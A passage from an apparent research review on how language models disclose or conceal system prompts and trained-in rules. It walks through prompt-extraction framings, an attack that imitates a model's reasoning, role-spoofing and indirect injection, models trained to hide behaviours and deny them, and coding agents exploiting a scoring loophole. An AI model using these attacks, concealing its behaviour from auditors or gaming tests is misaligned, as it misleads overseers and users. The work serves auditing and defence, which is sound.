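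Most answers described the same broad design, with a working memory that persisted between steps, an adjustable amount of computation, specialist components, a stage for checking results, and text output only at the end. Some answers were very specific. GPT-6 Astra said it could not inspect its full implementation, then proposed a system with 128 memory slots and up to 32 rounds of processing. Claude Opus 5 calculated that its design would need about 10.6 billion stored parameters. Typically, one or two of a model's ten sessions went into much more detail than the rest.

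Khadangi calls this blueprint confabulation. The term fits some answers better than others, because a proposal that a model clearly labels as hypothetical makes no false claim about the present. But some of Gemini's later wording could pass for a description of the existing model, and readers may see only a screenshot of a diagram, without the caveat that came several pages earlier.

The similarity between sessions could make such a diagram look like a leak. How much agreement should count depends on how likely it would be if the account were false:

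odds that the account is true, after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if true / chance of agreement if false)

The models were likely to agree even if none of them knew anything about its own design, because published research that all of them could have learned from describes nearly all of the components. Both Claude models consistently proposed reading text as raw bytes, but a well-known published design does the same, so the proposal isn't necessarily a clue to Anthropic's plans. By contrast, the Bing Chat leaks were unlikely to agree on the codename Sydney unless it was real.

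Ten sessions with one model are not independent, so these designs could score highly on an agreement measure like the one Zheng and colleagues used even if the disclosed rules are false.

To test the framing, Khadangi ran further sessions without mentioning the children. The answers varied more and did not settle on the same design. This suggests that the framing made a difference, but Khadangi does not report how many of these sessions there were or any measure of how similar the answers were. The first message also combined the mention of children with a demand for transparency, an invitation to speak freely and a warning that avoiding the question could harm the children. Any of these might have caused the effect. A stronger test would change one at a time and have raters compare the answers without knowing which framing produced them.

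Even if the effect is real, the framing made the answers more consistent but no easier to check. An auditor who took consistency as a sign of truth would have trusted them more without good reason.

### Models trained to hide a known behaviour

Researchers can measure the accuracy of a model's disclosures directly if they train the hidden behaviour into the model themselves. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, inventing citations on AI safety, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

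An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what the model was hiding. The team repeated this 16 times per model with each set of tools and counted a run as successful if any of the ten guesses was right.

| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Unusual ways of prompting, with prompts it wrote itself | 34.5–35.0% |
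| The same ways of prompting, with varied prompts from a helper model | 51.6–58.0% |
| A change to the model's internal activity intended to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Unusual prompting helped only when the investigator had a large and varied supply of prompts. Most of that gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The hardest models to audit had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. The investigator succeeded with these models in an average of 22.2% of runs across all the tools, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

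The investigator often succeeded without needing a confession. A model that flatters every user shows this hidden behaviour in ordinary replies, so the investigator could identify it from those. One set of models secretly withheld information that might lead to animals being harmed, and the investigator identified this behaviour in 60 of 64 runs using only ordinary conversation.

These rates do not measure how often guesses were correct. A successful run could include nine wrong guesses, so a success rate of 58% is possible even if only 5.8% of all guesses were right. This matters because the honesty adjustment often made models admit to misconduct they had not been trained in, and the investigator then wasted time on false leads.

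Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, measured false confessions more directly. They questioned the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, which had no planted behaviour, about four of the AuditBench traits. It confessed to each trait on seven or eight of 40 questions (17.5% to 20%). Two newer Qwen models confessed to each trait at most once (2.5%).

The rate of false confessions strongly affects how far an auditor can trust a confession. Suppose one model in ten has a certain hidden rule, and a model with the rule admits it half the time. In 100 models, five would confess truthfully. If 20% of the models without the rule also confessed, there would be 18 false confessions, and only 22% of all confessions would be true. If only 2.5% of them did, about 69% would be true.

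Llama's answers also depended on the wording of the question. It said yes when Cooney and colleagues asked if it had a hidden objective, and no when they asked if it had a secret one. They put the same questions to another version of Llama, which earlier researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the software that scores a model's answers. This version falsely claimed to have a secret objective of taking over the world, but denied having been trained to exploit those flaws.

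A false denial is just as hard to interpret, because the model might be hiding the behaviour or might have no way to report it. Cooney and colleagues point out that the AuditBench team checked whether the models behaved as intended, not whether the models believed they behaved that way. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that their models have some awareness of their behaviour, because they often confessed to it before being trained not to. That is reasonable evidence, but Llama's false confessions weaken it.

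### Models trained to withhold facts

Planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than those that arise in commercial training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used models whose developers had already trained them to withhold information. Several Chinese models refuse or falsely answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer correctly, which shows they have the information.

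The team wrote 90 questions and compiled more than 1,500 reference facts, using answers from GPT-4.1 mini that another model then checked. They asked each question ten times. A fact counted as stated if more answers gave it correctly than contradicted it, and as contradicted if the reverse was true.

The table compares plain questioning with whichever method recovered the most facts from each model. These methods included general honesty training, examples of factual answers to other questions, and unusual formatting. The share correct is the number of facts stated divided by the number stated or contradicted.

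| Model | Plain: stated | Plain: contradicted | Plain: share correct | Best method: stated | Best method: contradicted | Best method: share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8% | 22.2% | 76% | 85.9% | 8.3% | 91% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.5% | 43.8% | 38% | 73.2% | 20.2% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1% | 24.8% | 51% | 92.0% | 3.6% | 96% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 30.8% | 57% | 91.7% | 2.2% | 98% |
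| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 32.2% | 55% | 80.5% | 7.2% | 92% |

For all five models, the method that recovered the most facts also reduced the number of contradictions, so a model can disclose more without inventing more. The share counted as correct is probably too high, though, because it leaves out false statements that did not contradict a reference fact.

In the smallest model, disclosure and invention rose together. When the team used a version of Qwen3-VL-8B with its tendency to refuse removed, refusals fell from 17.6% to 0.6% of answers, and the average answer gave 24.5% of the reference facts instead of 14.1%. But the share of answers with at least one contradiction also rose, from 45.4% to 57.8%, which an auditor who measured only refusals would have missed.

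Telling the models in the system prompt to be truthful did little. It raised the share of facts they stated from 68.8% to 76.1% for Qwen3-32B and from 26.5% to 26.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

The team also tested whether models could recognise their own false answers. When asked directly if its last answer contained errors, Qwen3-VL-8B said yes more often after truthful answers (51.6%) than after untruthful ones (20.5%). When the team presented the same answers as another model's work, the model flagged 95.5% of the untruthful ones and 29.0% of the truthful ones. Qwen3-32B also wrongly flagged fewer truthful answers when they seemed to be another model's. As in the experiments by Blandfort and Pawar, models answered better when the question was not about themselves.

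Many published texts describe the Tiananmen Square protests, so a model that withholds facts about them can still have learned those facts, and a researcher can check its answers. A policy trained into a model, however, may not be written down anywhere. Techniques that recover suppressed facts may therefore recover nothing about a policy, or may produce a general account like the one Mittal's questions produced.

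### What would verify each kind of rule

The best way to check a disclosed system prompt is to compare it with the actual text, which Zheng and colleagues had for Grok because xAI had published it. The published version has to be the one in use on the day of the disclosure, since companies revise prompts often, and it may leave out messages that the model's provider adds. The library could settle the patron's question about the waiver table by comparing the table with the sentence its staff wrote.

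If the disclosed text matches the assistant's actual instructions, the assistant reported them correctly, but it may not follow them. Checking whether it does, or whether a trained-in policy is as described, requires evidence from behaviour. Suppose a model's stated rule is to refuse a type of request unless the purpose is educational. A tester can send pairs of requests that differ only in whether they mention an educational purpose, but would need several wordings of each pair and repeated attempts. If the model refuses about as often either way, the stated exception is false. Mittal's score could rarely detect a false exception like this, because it depended almost entirely on requests that gave no educational purpose.

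Behaviour can also reveal a rule that a model denies. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to treat every user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked directly, the model replied that it had no information, but it used feminine forms when a user asked for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery.

A model's stated reason for a refusal is weaker evidence of its rules than the refusal itself. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) finds that models refusing to work with Wikipedia pages applied their stated reasons inconsistently to similar content. The study treats those reasons as language that models have learned to use when refusing, which may not reflect how they reached the decision.

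Checking for filters outside the model requires records from the company that runs them. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, 2% of requests returned an error message indicating that a safety filter had blocked them. The researchers could exclude these cases because they could see the error. Mittal received similar errors from Microsoft's Azure service, including one for a request to o4-mini, but counted them as refusals by the model. Some of the refusals in Mittal's audit therefore came from a filter that the model could not have described.

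A user of a finished product may see no such error. If a filter on the library's website blocked every message containing the word "waiver", neither the patron nor the assistant could identify the cause. The library would have to check the filter's log to find out which rule blocked the message.

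## Theory and measurements inside models: why framing works and how it relates to prompt injection

Logs and archived prompts can show whether a disclosed rule is genuine, but not why a model withholds it in response to one request and reveals it in response to another. Suppose the library assistant refuses to say which topics it may not discuss, but then translates its instructions into French when asked, including the rule on fee waivers. Researchers have proposed several explanations for lapses like this, mostly while studying jailbreaks and prompt injection. The table applies five of them to the library example.

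| Explanation | Why the assistant might translate the rule | What should reduce disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Training to be helpful outweighs the order to keep the rule private | A stronger secrecy order |
| Mismatched generalisation | Refusal training covered open questions about rules but not translation | Adding document tasks to that training |
| Task fit | Translating the text looks like part of the job | Defining the job so that it excludes the instructions |
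| Role confusion | The request registers as coming from someone with more authority | Wording that sounds like an ordinary patron |
| Unintended leakage | Anything in the input can influence what the model writes | Keeping the rule out of the input |

Several of these could contribute to the same reply. They differ in what an experimenter would have to change to prevent the disclosure.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

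Two of the explanations come from *Jailbroken*, a 2023 analysis by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt of why safety training fails. The first, competing objectives, is that models learn to continue text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a request can bring these objectives into conflict. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that a model may have a skill, such as decoding Base64, that its safety training didn't cover.

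Both ideas come from work on harmful content, but they extend to confidential rules. If helpfulness competes with secrecy, a clear instruction to keep the prompt secret should reduce disclosure. Such an instruction did stop GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 from answering open requests for their prompts. But competition alone doesn't explain why a translation request succeeds when an open request fails, since both would reveal the same text. Explaining that requires assuming that training rewards translating more strongly than answering questions about rules, which outsiders cannot check.

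Mismatched generalisation explains the difference more directly. If developers trained refusal mainly on open requests, models should refuse those almost every time and document tasks less reliably. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) supports the first half of this prediction. The researchers gave eight models a secret number and asked for it with five open requests, repeating the test with four numbers. All 160 requests failed, although statistical decoders recovered information about the number from other text the models wrote. Each model faced only 20 requests, so one that disclosed the number 10% of the time would have had a 12% chance of not disclosing it in any of them.

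In the Nevan study, many first disclosures came through document work, which fits the second half. The newest models' resistance fits it too, if their developers have since added such tasks to the training. But developers rarely publish their refusal examples, and without them almost any leak can be explained afterwards as a gap in training. A fair test would be to train an open-weight model to refuse only direct requests for its rules, then measure how often it discloses them in document tasks.

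In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a different skill. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-27B to identify who sent a passage despite misleading content, and another to do so despite counterfeit message markers. Each copy did very well on new examples of the problem it was trained on. The copy trained on markers did not improve on misleading content, and the copy trained on content improved only slightly on some of the markers. Narrow training can evidently leave a closely related weakness in place, so a similar gap in refusal training is plausible.

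### Task fit and unintended leakage

A model might also disclose a rule because doing so looks like part of its task. Mouzouni (2026) developed this idea in *Mapping the Exploitation Surface* from about 10,000 trials with coding agents. Each agent had to write a function that passed a set of tests, but the test software contained a loophole, such as a hidden file that produced a perfect score. Every system prompt told the agent to respect all rules and access policies, while the rest of the prompt varied across 37 versions.

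Claude Sonnet 4 used the hidden file in 0 to 2% of trials with an ordinary prompt and in 38 to 40% when the prompt presented the exercise as a puzzle. Praising the agent's ability, offering bonuses, setting deadlines and threatening dismissal had no detectable effect. An instruction to list every file on the computer also had no effect, but an instruction to check for hidden files raised the rate to 18%. Mouzouni concludes that the agents did what seemed to be part of the task without weighing each action against the rule.

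On this account, documentation framing works because reproducing text is part of a translator's or editor's job. A claimed role should matter only if it changes the assistant's job. A library patron who claims to be auditing the assistant changes what it is supposed to do, whereas claiming to be the library's finance officer changes only who is asking. Mouzouni's results show a similar difference. Describing the agent as an elite engineer had no effect, but security roles, whose work includes looking for weaknesses, raised the rate to 8–10% on Claude Sonnet 4 and as high as 18% on OpenAI's o4-mini.

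An earlier exploratory test supports the same conclusion. The agent never used the loophole in 50 trials when it was given only a character, but used it in all 50 when it was also given permission to disregard rules. The test used one task and a prompt chosen for its strong effect, so the size of the increase is weak evidence about other settings.

Mouzouni presents task fit as a description of the results, not a verified mechanism. The puzzle framing might have made the rule less prominent or made searching more likely. It also hinted that there was something to find, so the word "puzzle" may not have caused the effect. With 50 trials per version, the study had only about a 30% chance of detecting an effect that raised the rate from zero to 5%, so the null results rule out large effects but not small ones.

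The results may not transfer to disclosure either. GPT-4.1 never used the loophole in 1,850 trials, but it revealed its planted code to Zoppi Serpa's team when asked for a paraphrase, a different kind of reframing.

All seven models in *Can You Keep a Secret?* leaked information about a secret word in unrelated writing, without any persuasion. Instructions to suppress the word generally reduced the leakage but had no measurable effect on Claude Opus. Models with 3 or 8 billion parameters did not leak, while leakage reached 83 to 84% in models with at least 12 billion parameters from two families. Such leakage can explain why a model hints at its system prompt, but not why it translates the whole prompt.

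### Role confusion

The most developed theory concerns how models identify the source of each part of their input. Software labels the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's private reasoning, its answers and the output of tools. Users cannot normally write genuine labels, so a model that relied on them would be hard to fool. In their ICML paper *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models rely more on how passages sound than on their labels. They call the resulting errors role confusion.

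To measure this, the team built role probes in four steps:

1. They took passages of ordinary web text that did not belong to a conversation.
2. They made a copy of each passage for every label, with identical wording.
3. They ran the copies through a model and recorded its hidden state, a long list of numbers, at each token.
4. They trained a simple classifier to predict the label from those numbers.

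For a hidden state h, the classifier gives each role r a probability:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h + b_k)

The weights w and offsets b come from training, and the sum runs over all the roles. Because the wording was the same in every copy, the classifier could learn only the label's effect inside the model. The probability for the user label therefore measures how strongly a token registers as user text, and the probabilities for the other labels do the same for their roles.

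The team first applied the probes to a conversation with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. The model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning on average with correct labels and 83% with all labels removed. When the team labelled the entire conversation as user text, the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. Across four open-weight models, passages written by users kept user scores of 76 to 88% even inside a tool label. A passage's style produced the same internal signal as a label, and when the two conflicted, the scores usually matched the style.

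To see whether this affected safety, the team tested an attack that adds an imitation of the model's own reasoning to a harmful request. It succeeded 61% of the time on average across six OpenAI models. When another language model replaced the imitations' characteristic style with ordinary prose but kept the argument, average success fell to 10%. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications worked about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%).

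The attack succeeded more often when probe scores were higher. On gpt-oss-20b, the imitations averaged a reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. Rewriting the imitations reduced their score to 29%. When Ye and colleagues sorted 626 attempts by score, the attack succeeded in 9% of the lowest-scoring group and 90% of the highest.

A second experiment more closely resembles claiming a role. The team hid one fixed command in web pages and varied the surrounding text, sometimes attributing the command to the user. These attributions raised the command's user score. The command succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 70% of the time in the highest. The score also predicted success among commands attributed to the same source. In the team's statistical model, a rise of 10 percentage points in the score multiplied the odds of success by about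 1.8.

### Limits of the role-confusion evidence

The rewriting experiment shows that style matters, but it is weaker evidence that style matters because the model mistakes the source of the text. Certain phrases might encourage compliance directly and raise the reasoning score as a side effect. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to change the internal signal without changing the text.

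Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, show why that step is necessary. They gave models conflicting instructions in the system prompt and the user's message, such as two different output formats. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts. Yet a probe of its activity just before it replied predicted with 97% accuracy which instruction it would follow, compared with 80% for predictions from the type and style of the conflict.

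The team then altered that activity on four of the conflicts, where the model originally followed the system prompt 13% of the time. Using the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this to only 16%, while using an average of four other directions raised it to 53%. A probe can therefore detect a signal accurately without identifying what controls the behaviour. These results do not contradict role confusion, because the probes predicted which instruction the model would follow, not who had written it.

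Models also use cues other than style. Edelman and colleagues asked models whether a passage had come from a tool. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but counterfeit message markers did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content. Ye's team found that position matters too. In gpt-oss-20b, unlabelled text at the start of the input scored close to 100% as system text, while a genuine system prompt placed 100 tokens later scored about 5%.

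Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these cues in nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, the model followed the first one in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either. In tasks about choosing a tool or a file location, a developer's policy won less often in the genuine system message than when the same text came first in a user message with a written heading. The gap was 6 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering. The conflicts did not involve secrets, but the results make it unsafe to assume that a secrecy order has authority just because it is in the system prompt.

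Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) report in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* that leading closed models now mostly resist the original attack. They suspect that these models have learned to discount reasoning that does not sound like their own. If so, the models still rely on style to recognize their own reasoning, and a better imitation might work.

### Personas and source labels

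In this research, "role" can mean either a persona, which is a character the model plays, or a source label, which identifies who wrote a message. When the patron asks the library assistant to play a long-serving employee, the message carries a user label and sounds like a user's message. The model can correctly identify the user as the source and still play the part. Role confusion therefore gives no reason to expect the persona to increase disclosure.

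In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three open-weight models as they played 275 characters. They subtracted the average activity for the characters from the average for the ordinary assistant to get a direction that measures how assistant-like the model currently is. Pushing the activity away from the assistant end made the models more likely to identify as something else. Keeping activity along this direction within its normal range reduced harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks.

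They also found that pressing a model to reflect on its own processes tended to move it away from its assistant persona. An auditor who asks a long series of questions about a model's rules might therefore change the persona that answers them, even without asking for role-play.

A persona doesn't seem to replace the assistant completely. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal features of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, when it answered as itself, played a persona or wrote a story. At three depths in the network, the personas shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the assistant, while story characters shared only 1, 7 and 4. Strengthening certain assistant features could make a persona acknowledge being an AI. This fits Diep's finding that many surgeon personas admitted to being an AI once they had permission. However, Danilov's team used emotional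 conversations and did not test confidential rules.

*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) examined how Llama 3.1 8B handled conflicts between the system prompt and the user, and conflicts within a user's message where authority was expressed in words, such as between a chief executive's instruction and an intern's. The internal directions associated with the two kinds of conflict were almost unrelated.

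Zeng then measured how much each instruction contributed to the first token of the reply. An instruction backed by majority opinion contributed at least as much as the competing instruction in 71% of prompts, while an instruction in the system prompt did so in only 7%. Evidence about source labels may therefore explain little about why a cited authority is persuasive, at least in this model and for conflicts over things like length and language.

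Role confusion could still explain why some claimed roles work. If stating that a command came from the user raises its user score, a user's claim to be the developer might raise a message's system score. None of the five models that Abbas and Xu tested accepted an unsupported claim to be the developer, which counts against this explanation. But their test asked the models to confirm an identity, and a message could gain some authority without the model confirming the claim.

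Documentation framing poses a technical problem for the theory. These models process text in order, so their internal activity for the system prompt is already fixed when the patron's message arrives. A role probe would give the library's instructions the same scores whether the patron then asked for them openly or for a translation. The framing can only affect how the model processes the patron's message or produces its reply.

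Researchers could look for it there by planting a rule, sending many versions of each framed request, and checking whether a request's system score predicts disclosure among requests with the same framing. There is some reason to expect a measurable signal, since *The Model's Tell* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Dong and colleagues that a model's hidden states can predict prompt leakage before the model produces any output. Prediction alone would not show whether the signal reflects the apparent source, the apparent task or a conflict between instructions.

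### When a request for rules is prompt injection

Researchers classify prompt extraction in different ways. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues count it as a possible outcome of injection, and define a successful injection as one where the model completes an injected task in place of its original task. The injected task can be harmless, such as writing a cheesecake recipe instead of summarising a book. *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions* (2024) likewise treats harmless-looking requests for a prompt as direct injection, meaning injection through the user's own message.

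Other papers separate prompt leaking from prompt injection. *SoK* (2024), an overview of what it calls prompt hacking, lists prompt leaking as a separate type. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) acknowledges some overlap but distinguishes injection, which aims to change what a model does, from leakage, which aims to obtain its internal text. Ye's team defines injection more narrowly, counting a user's message only if it imitates a more privileged source. A plainly worded translation request would not count, even if it led the model to reveal text it had been told to keep secret.

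A more practical test is whether the developer forbade the disclosure. If the developer did, a successful framed request from an untrusted user is direct prompt injection; otherwise it is an ordinary question. By this test, the disclosures in the Nevan study and the Bing Chat leaks resulted from direct injection. Those by custom GPTs can't be classified because nobody established which creators had asked for secrecy.

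Some cases remain unclear. A model may protect its prompt out of a trained-in habit even though the developer never asked it to, so a request that gets past the habit doesn't override any written instruction. A developer may also forbid quoting the prompt without saying whether the model may summarise it. The sender also matters, because if the library's web team sends the same request as the patron to test the assistant, the instruction comes from a trusted party and the disclosure is a test result, not an attack.

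### Comparison with indirect injection

In indirect injection, the instructions arrive in material that the model retrieves or receives from a tool, such as a web page or an email. The table compares this with a framed request that gets the model to break a secrecy order.

| | Framed request for confidential rules | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | The user's own message | A page, email, file or tool output |
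| Author | The user | A third party, often unknown to the user |
| Usual goal | Obtaining text that the model already has | Making an agent take an action or send data elsewhere |
| Usual victim | The developer | The user or the organisation running the agent |

These are typical cases, and the features can combine differently. For example, a web page could contain a request for the system prompt, or a user could try to make an agent misuse a tool.

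Disclosure often does less immediate harm than prompt injection. If the library's waiver rule leaks, more patrons will ask for a waiver, whereas a hidden command that takes over an agent with access to the library's records could expose what those patrons borrow. But attackers can also use a leaked prompt to prepare a more serious attack. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes a flaw in the coding agent Windsurf that let attackers use leaked prompt logic to exploit a poorly protected tool and extract configuration files. It also notes that OWASP, a software security organisation, listed prompt leakage among its ten main risks for language-model applications in 2025.

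Some lessons from injection research also apply to disclosure. Fixed tests can make a model look safer than it is. Ye and colleagues cite work in which human testers succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models that had scored almost perfectly on standard benchmarks. A disclosure test that uses a fixed list of requests has the same weakness, because real users can rephrase. Since training against one kind of deception barely protected Qwen against another, a developer who trains a model to refuse translation requests should not assume it will also refuse to fill in a form.

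Edelman and colleagues tested six models and found that commands hidden in tool output worked between 63% and 104% as often as the same commands from a genuine user. The test measured actions such as handling email and calendars, and it let the attacker insert any text into the tool's output. Its success rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model would translate a confidential rule.

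Methods that detect a false source do not carry over either. Edelman's team built a detector that compares a passage's true source, known to the software, with the source that a role probe infers. It separated clean inputs from successful deceptions almost perfectly. But it would find no mismatch in the patron's translation request, which comes from a user and sounds like one. The team acknowledges that the method cannot catch injections that do not misrepresent their source. They also distinguish impersonating a source from inventing scenarios to try to get around the instruction hierarchy, and most role-priming fits the second description.

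The two problems also require different decisions from the model. A web page has no authority to give orders, so a model that correctly identifies the page as retrieved text can usually ignore any commands in it. A library patron does have some authority, and the assistant should translate the borrowing rules for anyone who asks. Even if the assistant identified the source of every message perfectly, it would still have to distinguish a request to translate the borrowing rules from a request to translate its own instructions.

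## Developers' policies and tests of protection

OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies on how their models should answer when a user asks about the models' instructions. These policies help in judging the replies researchers have collected, because a developer may want a model to refuse to reveal its instructions but forbid it from falsely denying that it has any.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

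In the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI made confidentiality the default for system and developer messages. A model had to keep their exact text and full details private unless it had permission to share them, but it could usually tell users its identity, model family, capabilities, knowledge cutoff and available tools. The default covered a case that the instruction hierarchy left open, in which a developer's rules did not mention secrecy. OpenAI gave it the highest level of authority, so users could not cancel it, though developers could mark parts of their messages as shareable.

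Besides quotation, the rule prohibited paraphrases and descriptions of structure or procedure that would let someone reconstruct the text. An OpenAI model that translated its instructions into French for the library's patron would therefore break the policy as clearly as one that recited them in English. OpenAI compared the model to a customer-service agent who has studied a training manual and uses it to answer questions, but doesn't show it to customers or mention that it exists.

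One of OpenAI's worked examples resembles the library's situation. A shop's prompt contains two rules. The assistant cannot grant refunds, which store staff must approve, and it should use sympathetic language when explaining this to people who complain. The developer lets it share the first rule but not the second. If a customer asks for the whole prompt, the assistant should briefly decline. If the customer then asks whether it can give refunds, it should explain that staff have to approve them. OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation if it repeats the wording of the secrecy instruction.

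OpenAI has since revised the document. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 2026) announced an edition of 29 October built around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged, although OpenAI had moved or reworded many passages. The 2025 wording is therefore a guide to what OpenAI wanted from models tested before the revision, but may differ from the current wording.

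Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude also lets the model decline to share a system prompt. Claude may keep quiet about which company's model a product runs on, but it should not claim to be a different model. It should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Diep's permission experiment suggests that a developer can make such denials less likely by adding a sentence to the persona's prompt.

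Under the constitution, Claude should also tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot explain why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. Developers cannot override this. In the library, a patron who asked about waivers would at least learn that the assistant could not discuss them, which comes close to paraphrasing the rule. Anthropic accepts this small disclosure for the user's benefit, whereas under OpenAI's 2025 text, models were to avoid confirming or denying that confidential instructions exist.

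### Withholding and lying

An assistant can keep a rule about fees private by declining to discuss its instructions, which leaves the patron aware that something is missing. Claiming to have no instructions about fees also keeps the rule private, but it is a lie that gives the patron a false belief, and the patron may stop asking.

OpenAI illustrated the difference with a hidden instruction never to use a certain word. If a user asks whether the instructions contain that word, the model should decline to answer, because "yes" would reveal the instruction and "no" would be false. In another example, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. Giving the kilometres without comment would mislead the user about why the answer isn't in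 miles.

A refusal protects a secret only if the model would also refuse when there was no secret. If an assistant answers "no" when a topic is absent from its instructions but declines to answer when the topic is present, a user could go through a list of topics and treat each refusal as a "yes". Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro leaked information about its planted code in this way.

A model can avoid this leak by refusing all such questions, including harmless ones, or by lying about some of them. OpenAI's 2025 text permitted lying as a last resort when it was strictly necessary to protect information that a higher-ranked instruction had explicitly marked as confidential. It also permitted this when the user was clearly acting in bad faith to trick the model into revealing such instructions.

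Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive, including through technically true statements that create a false impression. Falsely denying that it has a system prompt would break this standard, even if a developer had ordered the denial.

OpenAI's exception protects secrets better against a clever questioner, but it makes denials harder to trust. An auditor who probes a model for hidden rules may look much like a user acting in bad faith. If the model denies having a rule, the auditor cannot tell whether the rule is absent or the model is lying under the exception. Under Anthropic's standard, a denial should be stronger evidence that the rule is absent, provided that training has made the model follow the standard.

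### Unverified claims of authority

OpenAI ties authority to a message's label, which the application sets. A patron who claims to be on the library's web team is still writing in a user message, so the claim adds no authority. Quoted text and tool outputs have no authority of their own, even if they contain what looks like an order from OpenAI.

Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. It treats claims about a user's profession as evidence to weigh. With good evidence that a user is a doctor, for example, Claude might be more willing to discuss maximum doses of a medicine, while remembering that people sometimes pose as doctors to get around its rules. The constitution also recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message and choosing the response that would work best across that group.

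In the library example, that exercise favours caution with the person who claims to be a finance officer. Most people who write to the public website are patrons, and a real finance officer can look up the waiver rule elsewhere. The person who claims to be a teacher and wants the borrowing rules explained to children deserves a full answer even if the claim is false, because those rules are public.

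Both approaches depend on accurate labels, which the flawed chat plugins that Kaya and colleagues found do not guarantee.

### Published system prompts

Some companies avoid part of the problem by publishing their prompts. Anthropic has posted the core system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024. xAI began posting Grok's prompts on GitHub in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to the prompt made Grok bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

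The published text omits some of what a model receives. Anthropic's pages apply only to its own apps, not to products that other companies build on Claude with their own prompts. In 2025 the pages also left out the instructions for tools such as web search, which made up a large part of what the model received. A user who compared an extracted prompt with the published one could have found long passages with no match and wrongly concluded that the model had invented them.

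OpenAI publishes its general policy but not the prompts. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, attributes this partly to "valid concerns about security and misuse". OpenAI does summarize some changes. In January 2026, its *Model Release Notes* announced a new personality prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant that would make the model more conversational and better at adapting its tone. Users learned the purpose of the change but could not check whether the wording did anything else.

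### Arguments for and against secrecy

Keeping a system prompt secret matters most commercially to a small firm whose product is mostly a prompt for another company's model. Anthropic and xAI lose less by publishing their prompts, since a competitor with the prompt still lacks the model.

Secrecy can also keep attackers from learning useful details about a product's exceptions and tools. OpenAI added that a detailed policy against revealing dangerous information can itself contain that information. Such a policy has to stay private even if the company generally favours openness, but this argument applies to only a small part of most prompts.

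Users, however, have an interest in knowing the rules that affect them. WhatsApp's instruction not to recommend a regulator mattered most to people who were locked out of their accounts, and they had no way of knowing that the advice they received was incomplete. OpenAI's 2025 policy would give such users limited protection. It barred models from applying hidden instructions in a way that misleads the user, but exempted instructions explicitly marked as confidential, so a company could hide an embarrassing rule by marking it confidential.

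Publishing a plain summary of the rules that affect users would meet much of this interest without giving competitors the full text. The library could state on its website that staff decide on fee waivers case by case, though it would lose the small advantage of not advertising them. However, a summary's value depends on the owner's willingness to include awkward rules, and outsiders cannot check whether any are missing without seeing the prompt.

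The security argument also depends on what the prompt is supposed to protect. In its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications, OWASP advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control. In one of its examples, a bank chatbot's prompt contains the daily transfer limit. A customer who learns the limit gains little if the bank's software enforces it. But if the bank relies on the prompt alone, it has a serious weakness even before anyone extracts the text, because a customer might persuade the chatbot to ignore the limit.

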